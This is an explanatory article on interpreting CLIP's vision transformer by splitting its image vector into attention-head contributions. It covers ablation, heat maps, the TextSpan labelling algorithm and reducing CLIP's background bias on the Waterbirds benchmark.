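# Text-based decomposition of CLIP's attention heads and neurons

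## CLIP, its image encoder and the Waterbirds test

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the sentence matches the picture. Systems for classifying, segmenting and generating images use these vectors, but people can learn almost nothing from the numbers alone about what they encode or which part of the network produced them.

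Text-based decomposition splits CLIP's image vector into the contributions of individual parts of the image encoder, then describes each contribution in words. This works because CLIP places words and images in the same space. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt introduced the method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) and used it to reduce a known error in CLIP, which often misclassifies birds that appear in front of unusual backgrounds.

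### Training on captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first had a network predict each image's caption, but it learned slowly because one photograph can have many captions and the exact wording is hard to guess. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch with its own text. This made learning about four times as efficient as predicting an unordered set of caption words.

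Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared vector space, the joint space. The measure of closeness there is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors. A batch of N image-text pairs gives N × N similarities, N for true pairs and N² − N for false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives about a billion comparisons per step. The training objective is called contrastive because it contrasts true pairs with false ones. For each image, it converts the similarities to all texts in the batch into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true text. It does the same for each text across all images, and averages the two penalties.

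Any feature of an image that helps distinguish its caption from the others in the batch lowers CLIP's training loss, whether the feature belongs to an object or to the background. This includes open water behind a gull.

After training, CLIP can sort images into classes it was not specifically trained to recognise, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. A bare class name can be ambiguous ("boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete), and the texts in the training data are mostly full sentences, so Radford and colleagues put each name into the template "A photo of a {label}." On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the template raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the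 vectors from 80 different templates added another 3.5 points. Their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

Dividing by the length of the image vector scales every class's score by the same factor, so it cannot change which class wins. The winner depends only on the inner products between the image vector and a few fixed text vectors, so the text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier. Because inner products are linear, if the image vector is a sum of pieces, each piece adds its own share to each class's score, and one can calculate how much a given piece favoured "waterbird" over "landbird".

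Gandelsman and colleagues worked with OpenCLIP, an openly available family of CLIP models, rather than with OpenAI's own. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained such models with the same vision architectures as OpenAI's on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. Their ViT-L-14 model scores 75.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's model of that size. Despite the close scores, they found that OpenAI's models improve more with scale in classification and OpenCLIP's more in retrieval, and they suspect that the training data explains the difference. Because the models were trained separately, there is also no reason to expect an attention head or neuron in one to do the same job as the one with the same number in the other.

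### Inside the vision transformer

The image encoder in these models is a vision transformer, an architecture that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language processing. It treats an image as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. In the name ViT-L-14, "L" stands for "Large" and "14" is the width of a patch in pixels, so an input of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 in total. A linear map turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position to produce an image token.

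The encoder adds one more vector, the class token, which starts with the same learned value for every image and corresponds to no patch. This token has to collect information about the image because the encoder outputs only the token's final value. A last normalisation and a linear projection then convert that value from 1,024 numbers to the 768 of the joint space.

Between input and output lie 24 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network of a traditional kind). Neither block overwrites a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

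z ← z + attention(z), then z ← z + MLP(z)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call the running sum the residual stream and describe the blocks as reading from it and writing to it. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus 48 updates, two per layer, and the decomposition breaks down this sum.

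Information passes between tokens only in the attention block, which consists of 16 attention heads working in parallel. To update the class token, each head computes a positive weight for every token, including the class token itself. These weights depend on the image and add up to one. The head then multiplies each token's vector by a fixed value-output matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The weights determine where in the image the head takes information from, and the matrix determines what it writes for each token it attends to. Software usually joins the outputs of all heads and applies one large matrix to them, which obscures the fact that the heads act independently. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head and summing the heads' separate results gives exactly the same output.

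The MLP block processes each token separately. In a network of this size, it has 4,096 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. A neuron's output on an image patch can therefore reach the class token only if a later attention head carries it there.

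ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons, for a total of 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. The usual notation counts layers and heads from zero, so L22.H11 is head 11 in layer 22, the second-to-last layer.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the correct class in some data but does not define it. For example, most photographs of mallards contain water, so water is a useful hint that a bird is a mallard, but relying on it can lead to mistakes when a mallard is photographed in a forest.

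Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to measure how much a classifier relies on such a hint. They started from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, with a pixel-exact outline of each bird. They classed seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as "waterbird", and all other species as "landbird". They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show the ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

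Two classes on two backgrounds make four groups. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the background that matches their class. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water in the test images, because the rare combinations would otherwise have had too few images for a reliable estimate. The table gives the group sizes from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on training classifiers to be robust to spurious cues, and the zero-shot accuracy that Gandelsman and colleagues measured for the unaltered OpenCLIP ViT-L-14.

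| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 94.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 47.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 66.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 93.1% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Here that group is landbirds on water, at 47.7%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two classes.

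CLIP's average accuracy over the test images is 73.1%, which makes it look like a mediocre classifier, although it is excellent on half the groups and fails on another. If the four groups had the proportions of the training images, the same accuracies would average about 92%, and the failure would be almost invisible. Sagawa and colleagues saw this effect in a ResNet-50 that they trained on Waterbirds, which had an accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Their average uses the training proportions, while CLIP's 73.1% uses the test proportions, so the two averages are not comparable. The worst-group accuracies avoid this problem because they don't depend on the group proportions.

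The ResNet-50 learned the cue from the skewed training images of Waterbirds, which zero-shot CLIP never uses. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) attributes CLIP's error to imbalances in its pretraining data. This is plausible, since captioned photographs from the internet mostly show gulls by the sea.

The four accuracies also show that CLIP uses the bird as well as the background. On land scenes it classifies 66.2% of waterbirds and 5.2% of landbirds as waterbirds. On water scenes the figures are 93.1% and 52.3%. Replacing a landbird with a waterbird therefore raises the rate of "waterbird" classifications by 61 points on land and 41 on water. Replacing a land background with water raises it by 27 points for waterbirds and 47 for landbirds. The image vector contains information about both, and the practical question is whether one can remove the background information and keep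 the bird information.

Baselines vary somewhat between papers. Yeo and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.5% in the worst group and 72.3% on average for OpenCLIP ViT-L-14. For the larger ViT-H-14, they report 50.3% in the worst group, while Gandelsman and colleagues report 37.2%. Different class sentences or versions of the weights might explain the gap. Which group is worst also depends on the model. For ViT-H-14, Gandelsman and colleagues found that it was waterbirds on land. It is safest to compare results before and after an intervention within a single paper.

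### Mean-ablation and zero-ablation

Researchers use ablation to test whether part of a network matters for some behaviour, by disabling that part and measuring what changes. Two common forms are zero-ablation, which replaces the part's output with zero, and mean-ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of images, so that the part contributes the same value for every image.

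A head's contribution for image x can be written as m + d(x), where m is the average contribution and d(x) is the deviation from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models for reasoning, explains that zero-ablation removes both terms, while mean-ablation removes only d(x). In a two-class task like Waterbirds, removing m changes the gap between the "waterbird" and "landbird" scores by the same amount for every image. Borderline images then shift towards one class, and accuracy can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to what the head detects in each image. Mean-ablation avoids this shift because it keeps m.

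*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), also on language models, makes a more general objection, that zero is an arbitrary value because nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component. Averages are less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). However, the result then depends on which images or texts are averaged. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, the feasible versions of mean-ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so that study relied on zero-ablation.

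For CLIP's heads, the choice between mean-ablation and zeroing seems to matter little. Yeo and colleagues tried both and found no difference. Gandelsman and colleagues describe their Waterbirds intervention as mean-ablation in the main text but as zeroing in an appendix table caption. Either way, the intervention changes only what a head adds directly to the image vector, and later layers still receive the head's original output.

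The researcher first splits the image vector into one contribution per head. A search through a large set of candidate sentences then finds those that best describe how each contribution varies from image to image, and the researcher checks these labels against images. Next, the researcher picks the heads whose labels match the spurious cue. For Waterbirds, these are the heads for places and scenery. Finally, the researcher mean-ablates those heads and measures the accuracy of all four groups again.

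## Splitting an image representation into head contributions

The final class token is its starting value z₀ plus two updates from each layer. If aₗ is the update from the attention block of layer l and mₗ the one from its MLP block, the class token of ViT-L-14 ends up as

z₀ + (a₀ + a₁ + … + a₂₃) + (m₀ + m₁ + … + m₂₃)

The encoder then multiplies this vector by a projection matrix P. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

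image vector = P z₀ + Σ P aₗ + Σ P mₗ

The right-hand side has 49 terms for ViT-L-14, and each is a vector in the joint space that can be compared with the vector of a sentence. The sum holds even though later updates depend on earlier ones in complicated ways, because it uses only the values that the blocks produced for the given image. The formula omits one normalisation step, which is discussed below.

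### One table, two ways of adding it up

Each attention term splits further. If W is a head's value-output matrix and α its attention weight for a token, the piece that head h in layer l takes from token i and adds to the image vector is

c(i, l, h) = P · α(i, l, h) · W(l, h) · z(i, l)

where z(i, l) is the vector of token i as it enters layer l. Token 0 is the class token itself, and tokens 1 to 256 are the image patches. With 384 heads and 257 tokens, the attention part of a single image vector is a sum of 98,688 small vectors.

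These fit in a table with one row per head and one column per token. Adding up a row gives the head contribution, which is everything that one head adds directly to the image vector, from wherever in the image it came. Adding up a column gives the token contribution, which is everything that all heads together took from one position:

head contribution(l, h) = Σᵢ c(i, l, h)

token contribution(i) = Σₗ Σₕ c(i, l, h)

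Both sets add up to the same total. Text labeling and ablation use the head contributions. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses the same split on the same ViT-L-14.

P and W are the same for every image, so a head's contribution varies between images only because the head attends to different positions or the tokens there contain different information. By a late layer, each image token also contains information from other patches, so the contribution from a token at a given grid position corresponds only loosely to the 14 by 14 pixels there.

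### A worked example

Suppose the joint space has two dimensions and the image vector has three parts, which come from head A, head B and everything else. The table gives made-up values for each part and its inner products with two text vectors.

| Part | Vector | Score for text 1, (0.6, 0.8) | Score for text 2, (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Head B | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
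| Remainder | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Image vector | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The image vector and both text vectors have length 1, so the inner products in the last row are also the cosine similarities. The similarity to text 1 is 0.96, of which heads A and B supply 0.38 each and the remainder supplies 0.20. The two heads supply equal amounts although their vectors point in quite different directions, so a head's score for one text is weak evidence of what that head writes in general.

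Classification depends only on the difference between the two columns. Head A favours text 2 by 0.08, head B favours text 1 by 0.06, and the remainder favours text 2 by 0.02, so CLIP chooses text 2. Suppose head A's average contribution over many images is (0.3, 0.3), which scores 0.42 for both texts. Mean-ablating head A replaces its contribution of (0.5, 0.1) with this average. The image vector becomes (0.6, 0.8), and CLIP chooses text 1 by 1.00 to 0.96. If head A had been responding to the background and text 1 named the correct bird, the ablation would have corrected an error.

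### Layer normalisation

Before the projection, the encoder normalises the final class token x:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 1,024 entries of x, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Division by σ is not a linear operation, which seems to spoil the sum. But for any given image, σ is just a number. With s = γ / √(σ² + ε), the formula becomes

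LN(x) = s ⊙ x − (μ s − β)

which is a scaling followed by a shift. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ while the network processes the image. They absorb the scale s into the projection matrix and divide the shift equally among all the c(i, l, h). The pieces then add up to the encoder's actual output again.

The equal division is a convention. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, repeat the derivation but spread the shift over the starting class token and the MLP terms as well. Only the β part of the shift is independent of the image, because the encoder computes μ and σ for each image, though they describe the whole shift as independent. Subtracting each term's own mean would avoid most of the arbitrariness, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Only β would then need to be divided among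 the terms.

The decomposition keeps the scale at its measured value, which is a simplification. The scale depends on the whole class token, so removing one head's output inside the network would slightly rescale all the others.

The encoder also normalises the input of every attention and MLP block. Each block's output is still added to the residual stream in the same way, so the only change to the formula for c(i, l, h) is that the normalised token replaces z(i, l).

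### Which parts matter on ImageNet

The split is exact whether or not its parts are interpretable, and most of the parts matter little for classification. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of all MLP blocks at once with their averages over ImageNet's validation images, then measured zero-shot accuracy. In a second test, they did the same to the column for token 0, which contains the heads' contributions from the class token.

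| Model | Unaltered | MLPs ablated | Token 0 ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 69.37% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 74.38% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.89% | 76.29% |

Removing the direct effects of the MLPs lowers accuracy by 1.13 percentage points in ViT-L-14, 1.65 in ViT-H-14 and 3.18 in ViT-B-16. In ViT-B-16, ablating both parts lowers accuracy slightly less than ablating the MLPs alone, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

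Peng and colleagues ran a similar test on four OpenCLIP models, using averages over a batch of images. Ablating the MLPs lowered accuracy by 0.79 to 1.11 percentage points. When they ablated all the attention layers, accuracy fell to between 0.03% and 0.18%, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

To find which attention layers are responsible for the model's accuracy, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated them cumulatively, from the first layer up to a chosen one. Accuracy barely changed until they reached the last four layers, then fell sharply. In ViT-L-14 these are layers 20 to 23, which contain 64 of the 384 heads. Their search for labels covers only those 64 heads, so a person can feasibly read all the results.

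Mean-ablation replaces a part with its average, so even a large part can be ablated without lowering accuracy if it varies little between images. This seems to be the case for the MLPs. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes the direct effects of MLP layers as close to constant.

### Direct and indirect effects

The MLPs and the first 20 layers still matter, because the late heads depend on the tokens that earlier blocks build up. The ablations above changed only direct effects, meaning what a component adds to the output without passing through later layers. An indirect effect is the change in the output that results when later layers respond to an altered component.

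A head's contribution can leave out more of its effect when the head is in an earlier layer. After a head in layer 23 writes to the class token, only the MLP block in the same layer can still process that output. A head in layer 20 has four MLP blocks and three attention layers after it. Every head also writes to the 256 image tokens, but the head's contribution excludes this output, which can reach the image vector only through later attention heads. So if a head in layer 21 detects a shoreline and a head in layer 22 copies this information, ablating the first head's direct effect doesn't remove the copy.

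One can also intervene inside the network, so that later layers work with the altered result. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) multiply a head's attention weights on the image tokens by 0.1 and rescale all its weights to sum to one, which moves much of the weight to the class token. They tried this on each of the 144 heads of a twelve-layer CLIP model trained on Chinese captions, testing how well it found the right image for a text. Suppressing a single head raised average recall from 79.9% to as much as 81.1%. The five most helpful suppressions were all in layers 9, 10 and 11. This agrees with the concentration of direct effects in late layers, although this kind of experiment cannot separate direct effects from indirect ones.

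An indirect effect, measured by intervening inside the network, can understate what a component normally does, just as a direct effect can. This happens when later layers compensate for the damage, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) give an example from OpenAI's ViT-B-32. When they replaced the activations of all neurons in layer 9 with averages and let the later layers respond, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they averaged only what those neurons send to the output through later attention heads (the second-order effect) and left the rest of the computation unchanged, accuracy fell further, to 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair.

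### Heat maps from the token contributions

The columns of the table show where in the image a score comes from. The inner product of each token contribution with a text vector gives one number per patch, and for ViT-L-14 these numbers form a 16 by 16 heat map. Gandelsman and colleagues drop token 0, which the ablation above justifies, and subtract the average heat map over all ImageNet class descriptions, so that patches with a high score for every text don't stand out. Because the scores are linear, subtracting the heat map for one text from that for another shows which regions raise the image's score for the first text relative to the second.

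They tested the heat maps on ImageNet-Segmentation, a set of 4,276 images with hand-drawn object outlines. They gave each method the correct class name and used a threshold to divide its heat map into object and background. The main measure is mIoU (mean intersection over union). *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) defines it for a single object as the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, calculated separately for object and background and then averaged. The token split reached an mIoU of 54.50 in 2023. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 47.47. It is by Chefer, Gur and Wolf and traces relevance backwards through the network.

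That lead has not held up everywhere:

| Comparison | Token split | Chefer, Gur and Wolf | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023 | 54.50 | 47.47 | 54.50 (token split) |
| Gandelsman and colleagues, 2024 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 59.0 (selected neurons) |
| *ConceptAttention*, 2025 | 54.50 | 61.95 | 71.04 (ConceptAttention) |

*ConceptAttention* takes its heat maps from Flux, an image generator, rather than from CLIP. Even attention rollout, a simple older baseline, scores 55.42 in its table, up from 40.64 in 2023, but the token split's figures are identical to those of 2023 on all three measures. Perhaps only the other methods were run again under new conditions, in which case the table doesn't show how the token split compares with Chefer's method. The gap between the token split and the best newer method is much larger.

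Comparing the columns with the patch tokens themselves gives better evidence that the columns carry local information. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) projected patch tokens from late layers of dozens of models straight into the joint space and compared them with the text. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-2B, the maps were almost always inverted, and the object's patches scored higher on average than the background in only 2.8% of images. CLIP's loss depends on the class token, so nothing in training requires a projected patch token to match a caption. But training does shape the attention weights and value-output matrices that carry information to the class token, and a token contribution has passed through both.

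*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) measured the difference on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with a box around each object. It added up each patch's contributions within one layer and checked whether the patch with the highest score for the object's name lay inside the object's box. For ViT-L-14, the highest-scoring patch was inside the box in 68.9% of cases with contributions from the last layer, compared with 14.0% with the final patch tokens. The three layers before the last gave results between 60.8% and 64.9%.

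Finding an object is easier than tracing its outline. On five segmentation datasets with many classes, Liu and colleagues obtained an average mIoU of 25.6 by reading ViT-B-16's last-layer contributions directly, and 39.8 after adding a step that combines information from related patches. Neither figure is comparable with the single-object scores above. A likely reason for the difficulty is that the token heat maps tend to highlight the most distinctive parts of an object rather than all of it, as Gandelsman and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper.

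One can also leave the table unsummed and map each patch's contribution through a single head. Gandelsman and colleagues found that, for head L22.H13 and the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed the most.

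## Naming what a head writes with TextSpan

An algorithm called TextSpan selected the sentence about Paris as one of 60 for head L22.H13. Gandelsman and colleagues designed TextSpan to describe a head in words. It takes a large pool of candidate sentences and one head's contributions for many images, and returns the few sentences that best account for how the contributions differ between images.

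### What the sentences have to explain

TextSpan works with the deviations d(x) from a head's average contribution, since the average is the same for every image and says nothing about what the head detects. For K images, it looks for a set T of m sentences with a high explained variance:

V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T d(xₖ)‖²

Here Proj_T d(xₖ) is the weighted sum of the text vectors in T that is closest to d(xₖ), the deviation for image k. The maximum is the total variance, (1/K) Σₖ ‖d(xₖ)‖², which a set reaches if weighted sums of its vectors reproduce every deviation exactly. The labels describe the deviation, which is the same part of a contribution that mean-ablation removes.

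If T could contain any directions, principal component analysis would solve the problem exactly. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. But these directions don't come with names. Requiring each direction to be the vector of a sentence makes the labels readable but the search much harder, because a pool of 3,498 sentences contains more than 4 quadrillion sets of five and about 10¹³⁰ sets of 60.

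TextSpan avoids this search by choosing sentences greedily. It picks the best single sentence, then the best addition to it, and never revises a choice. The resulting set may not be the best one. For example, TextSpan might first pick a sentence that mixes two properties, even though two sentences that each describe one property would explain more together.

### The algorithm

TextSpan starts from the deviations d(xₖ), one per image, and the text vectors, one per candidate sentence. It first projects each text vector onto the space that the head's contributions span, which discards whatever this head never writes. Each round then has four steps:

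1. Take the inner product of every candidate r with every deviation d, and calculate the variance of each candidate's scores across the images.
2. Add the candidate with the highest variance, r*, to the list of labels.
3. Remove the direction of r* from every deviation: d ← d − (d · r* / r* · r*) r*.
4. Remove the same direction from every remaining candidate: r ← r − (r · r* / r* · r*) r*.

The rounds continue until the list has m sentences.

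Suppose a head's deviations for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). They average to zero, and their total variance is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 2.5. The pool contains three sentences, A, B and C.

| Sentence | Vector in round 1 | Variance | Vector in round 2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | **2.00** | already chosen | – |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | **0.50** |

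In round 1, sentence B has the scores 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, whose squares average 1.46. Sentence A has a higher average, 2.00, so TextSpan picks A and sets the first coordinate of every deviation and sentence vector to zero. The first two deviations become zero, and B shrinks to (0, 0.6). In round 2, TextSpan picks C, whose squared scores average 0.50, compared with 0.18 for B. A and C together explain all of the variance.

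B was a clear second in round 1 but was never selected. Its cosine similarity with A is 0.8, so picking A removed most of what B could have explained. This makes TextSpan less likely to produce lists that repeat one idea in different words.

Step 4 keeps each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that no variance counts twice. It doesn't lower B's score, because the original vector (0.8, 0.6) would also give 0.6 and −0.6 for the two remaining deviations.

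The example also shows that the scoring rule differs slightly from the objective. After round 1, B and C point in the same direction, so adding either one would explain all the remaining variance. TextSpan picks C because it scores candidates by their shortened vectors without rescaling them to length 1. That seems right for a labelling method, since C is about the remaining direction and B is mostly about something else.

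Scores of 2 and −2 add equally to the variance, so TextSpan can select a sentence because the head writes strongly in the opposite direction for many images. A label is therefore best read as the name of an axis along which the head's contribution varies, in either direction.

### Relation to matching pursuit

TextSpan resembles matching pursuit, a family of methods from signal processing that dates from 1993. These methods approximate a signal by a weighted sum of a few entries from a fixed dictionary. At each step, they choose the entry that best matches the part of the signal not yet approximated. The orthogonal version recalculates all the weights after each choice. The simultaneous orthogonal version also chooses one shared set of entries for many signals. In the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) describes TextSpan as simultaneous orthogonal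 matching pursuit with light modifications. In TextSpan, the signals are a head's contributions for different images, and the dictionary is the description pool.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies the simultaneous version to models that generate text and ranks entries by the sum of the absolute inner products instead of the variance. In the example above, A would score 4.0, B 4.4 and C 2.0, so B would come first. Variance squares the inner products, which gives more weight to the images where a head responds most strongly.

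For their dictionary, Basile and colleagues use the matrix that turns a language model's final vector into a score for each word or word fragment, so their labels are single words. For one head of the language model Mistral-7B, run on trivia questions, the first five labels were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Another head's list began with "COVID", "Soviet" and "Obama".

Maiorca tested whether TextSpan, which resembles principal component analysis, simply describes a head's first principal component. He used the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L model and the description pool of Gandelsman and colleagues. He ran TextSpan on each head's full contributions and orthogonal matching pursuit on the first component alone, then compared five sentences from each. For L22.H8, the two sets were extremely similar, almost five standard deviations closer than TextSpan's choices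 are to the pool in general. For L20.H8, they differed substantially but still shared some broad themes. So a head's role can be captured by a single direction or spread over several.

### The description pool

TextSpan can only return sentences from the pool it is given. To build their pool, Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, generic image characteristics, each about one thing, that together could describe almost any image. After looking at the results, they prompted it for more sentences of the kinds they had found, such as colours and letters. The final pool has 3,498 sentences.

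The labels depend partly on which sentences the researchers added to the pool by hand. A head can get five sentences about letters only if the pool contains at least five, and this pool has many because the researchers had already noticed a pattern involving letters. A head that responds to something the pool barely covers, such as camera lenses, would get loosely related sentences and appear to have no role. Finding heads that carry gender or age therefore requires a pool with enough terms for them.

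The pool also contains some garbled text. "Intrica wood carvingte" is the top label of both L20.H3 and L23.H0. Such text can become a label because the text encoder assigns a vector to any string, and TextSpan uses only the vector. Several example phrases from the ChatGPT prompt also became labels, including "An image with cold green tones" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat".

Gandelsman and colleagues compared this general pool with three alternatives:

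- The 3,498 most common English words.
- 3,498 random vectors that correspond to no text.
- 28,767 class-specific sentences. For each ImageNet class, they asked ChatGPT for 40 characteristics that hold for almost all images of the class, without naming the class itself.

They replaced the contribution of each head in the last four layers with its projection onto the head's selected directions, mean-ablated everything else, and measured ImageNet accuracy. The general pool beat both the common words and the random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. The class-specific pool, about eight times as large, reached higher accuracy than the general pool with short lists, which is unsurprising because ChatGPT wrote its sentences for the same classes that the test uses. With 60 sentences per head, the two pools were about equal.

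### How many labels, and from which images

With 60 sentences per head from the general pool, accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unaltered model. This small drop is less impressive than it sounds, because each head compresses its input to 64 numbers (1,024 divided by 16 heads) before writing its output. Its contributions therefore vary in only about 64 of the joint space's 768 dimensions, and almost any 60 directions would cover most of that variation. Short lists are a harder test of the wording, and they are what people read. Gandelsman and colleagues print the first five sentences for each of the 64 heads.

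The choice of images matters because TextSpan explains only the variation that they contain. If no image includes writing, the output of a head that responds to letters will vary little, and its labels will describe something else. Maiorca compared how the heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L model behave on ImageNet and on 13 other sets of images. Heads in the first layers behaved almost identically on all of them, but in the last layers a few heads per dataset behaved differently. L22.H11, for example, was extremely different on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of greyscale drawings of the ImageNet classes. A researcher who applies labels from ordinary photographs to Waterbirds assumes that the heads keep the same roles when birds are pasted onto new backgrounds.

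### Head roles in ViT-L-14

The following table gives the first three sentences for ten heads whose labels have a common theme.

| Head | Role | First three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | Geolocation | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert"; "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada"; "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" |
| L22.H2 | Type of location | "Urban park greenery"; "cozy home interior"; "Urban subway station" |
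| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects"; "Image with a four people"; "An image of the number 3" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V"; the same for F and D |
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color"; "Sepia-toned photograph"; "Minimalist white backdrop" |
| L23.H12 | Texture | "Image with polka dot patterns"; "Striped design"; "Checkered design" |
| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch"; "An isosceles triangle"; "An oval" |
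| L22.H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife"; "Majestic soaring birds"; "An image with dogs" |
| L22.H7 | Seasons | "Serene winter wonderland"; "Blossoming springtime blooms"; "Crisp autumn leaves" |
| L23.H4 | People | "Playful siblings"; "A photo of a young person"; "Image with three people" |

TextSpan supplies sentences for each head but no explicit concept label (*Pruning the Paradox*, 2025), so a person has to name the head's role. Letting a language model do the naming can save work. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labels five heads by hand, gives these to ChatGPT as examples, and has it name the property shared by each remaining head's sentences in several CLIP models.

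A head's name can be too broad or too narrow. Four of the first five sentences for L22.H11, the colour head, are about grey, sepia, white, or black and white, and Maiorca describes it as specialised in shades of grey. Brighter colours appear in the list for L22.H10, which begins with yellow and orange. The list for L23.H10, the counting head, includes sentences about numbers of people but also "The number fifteen". Maiorca found this head highly active on two datasets of digits, one handwritten and one from photographs of house numbers. Those images show numerals rather than things to count, so "numbers" may be a better name than "counting".

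Five different letters top the list for L22.H8. The head may tell letters apart, or it could equally write a single direction for "this image contains writing" that TextSpan needs several letter sentences to approximate, because no sentence in the pool matches it exactly. Maiorca's result fits the second explanation better, since this head's first principal component alone led to nearly the same labels. According to *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), other researchers have also reported letter-reading heads in late layers.

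Many roles belong to more than one head. The lists for L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H13 and L23.H6 all consist of countries and regions, and at least five heads have lists mostly about colour. L23.H12 and L22.H0 are both good candidates for texture. Gandelsman and colleagues give that label to L23.H12, although its fifth sentence is about the Galápagos Islands. All five sentences for L22.H0 describe patterns or techniques, such as houndstooth and pointillism. Removing a cue from the image vector will therefore usually require ablating several heads.

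Gandelsman and colleagues call L22.H3 an object head in one figure caption and a location head in another. The first five sentences TextSpan picks for it are about legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, so the location caption probably has the wrong head number. The same mistake in an experiment that ablates all location heads would remove the wrong information.

### Heads with mixed lists

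Many heads have no obvious theme:

| Head | First five sentences, shortened |
|---|---|
| L20.H10 | a bowl; a bottle; nostalgic pathways; a laptop; an ocean view |
| L21.H4 | dogs; a bridge; the letter R; dramatic skies; castle walls |
| L22.H4 | dogs; toddlers; a waterfront; sports; a baby |
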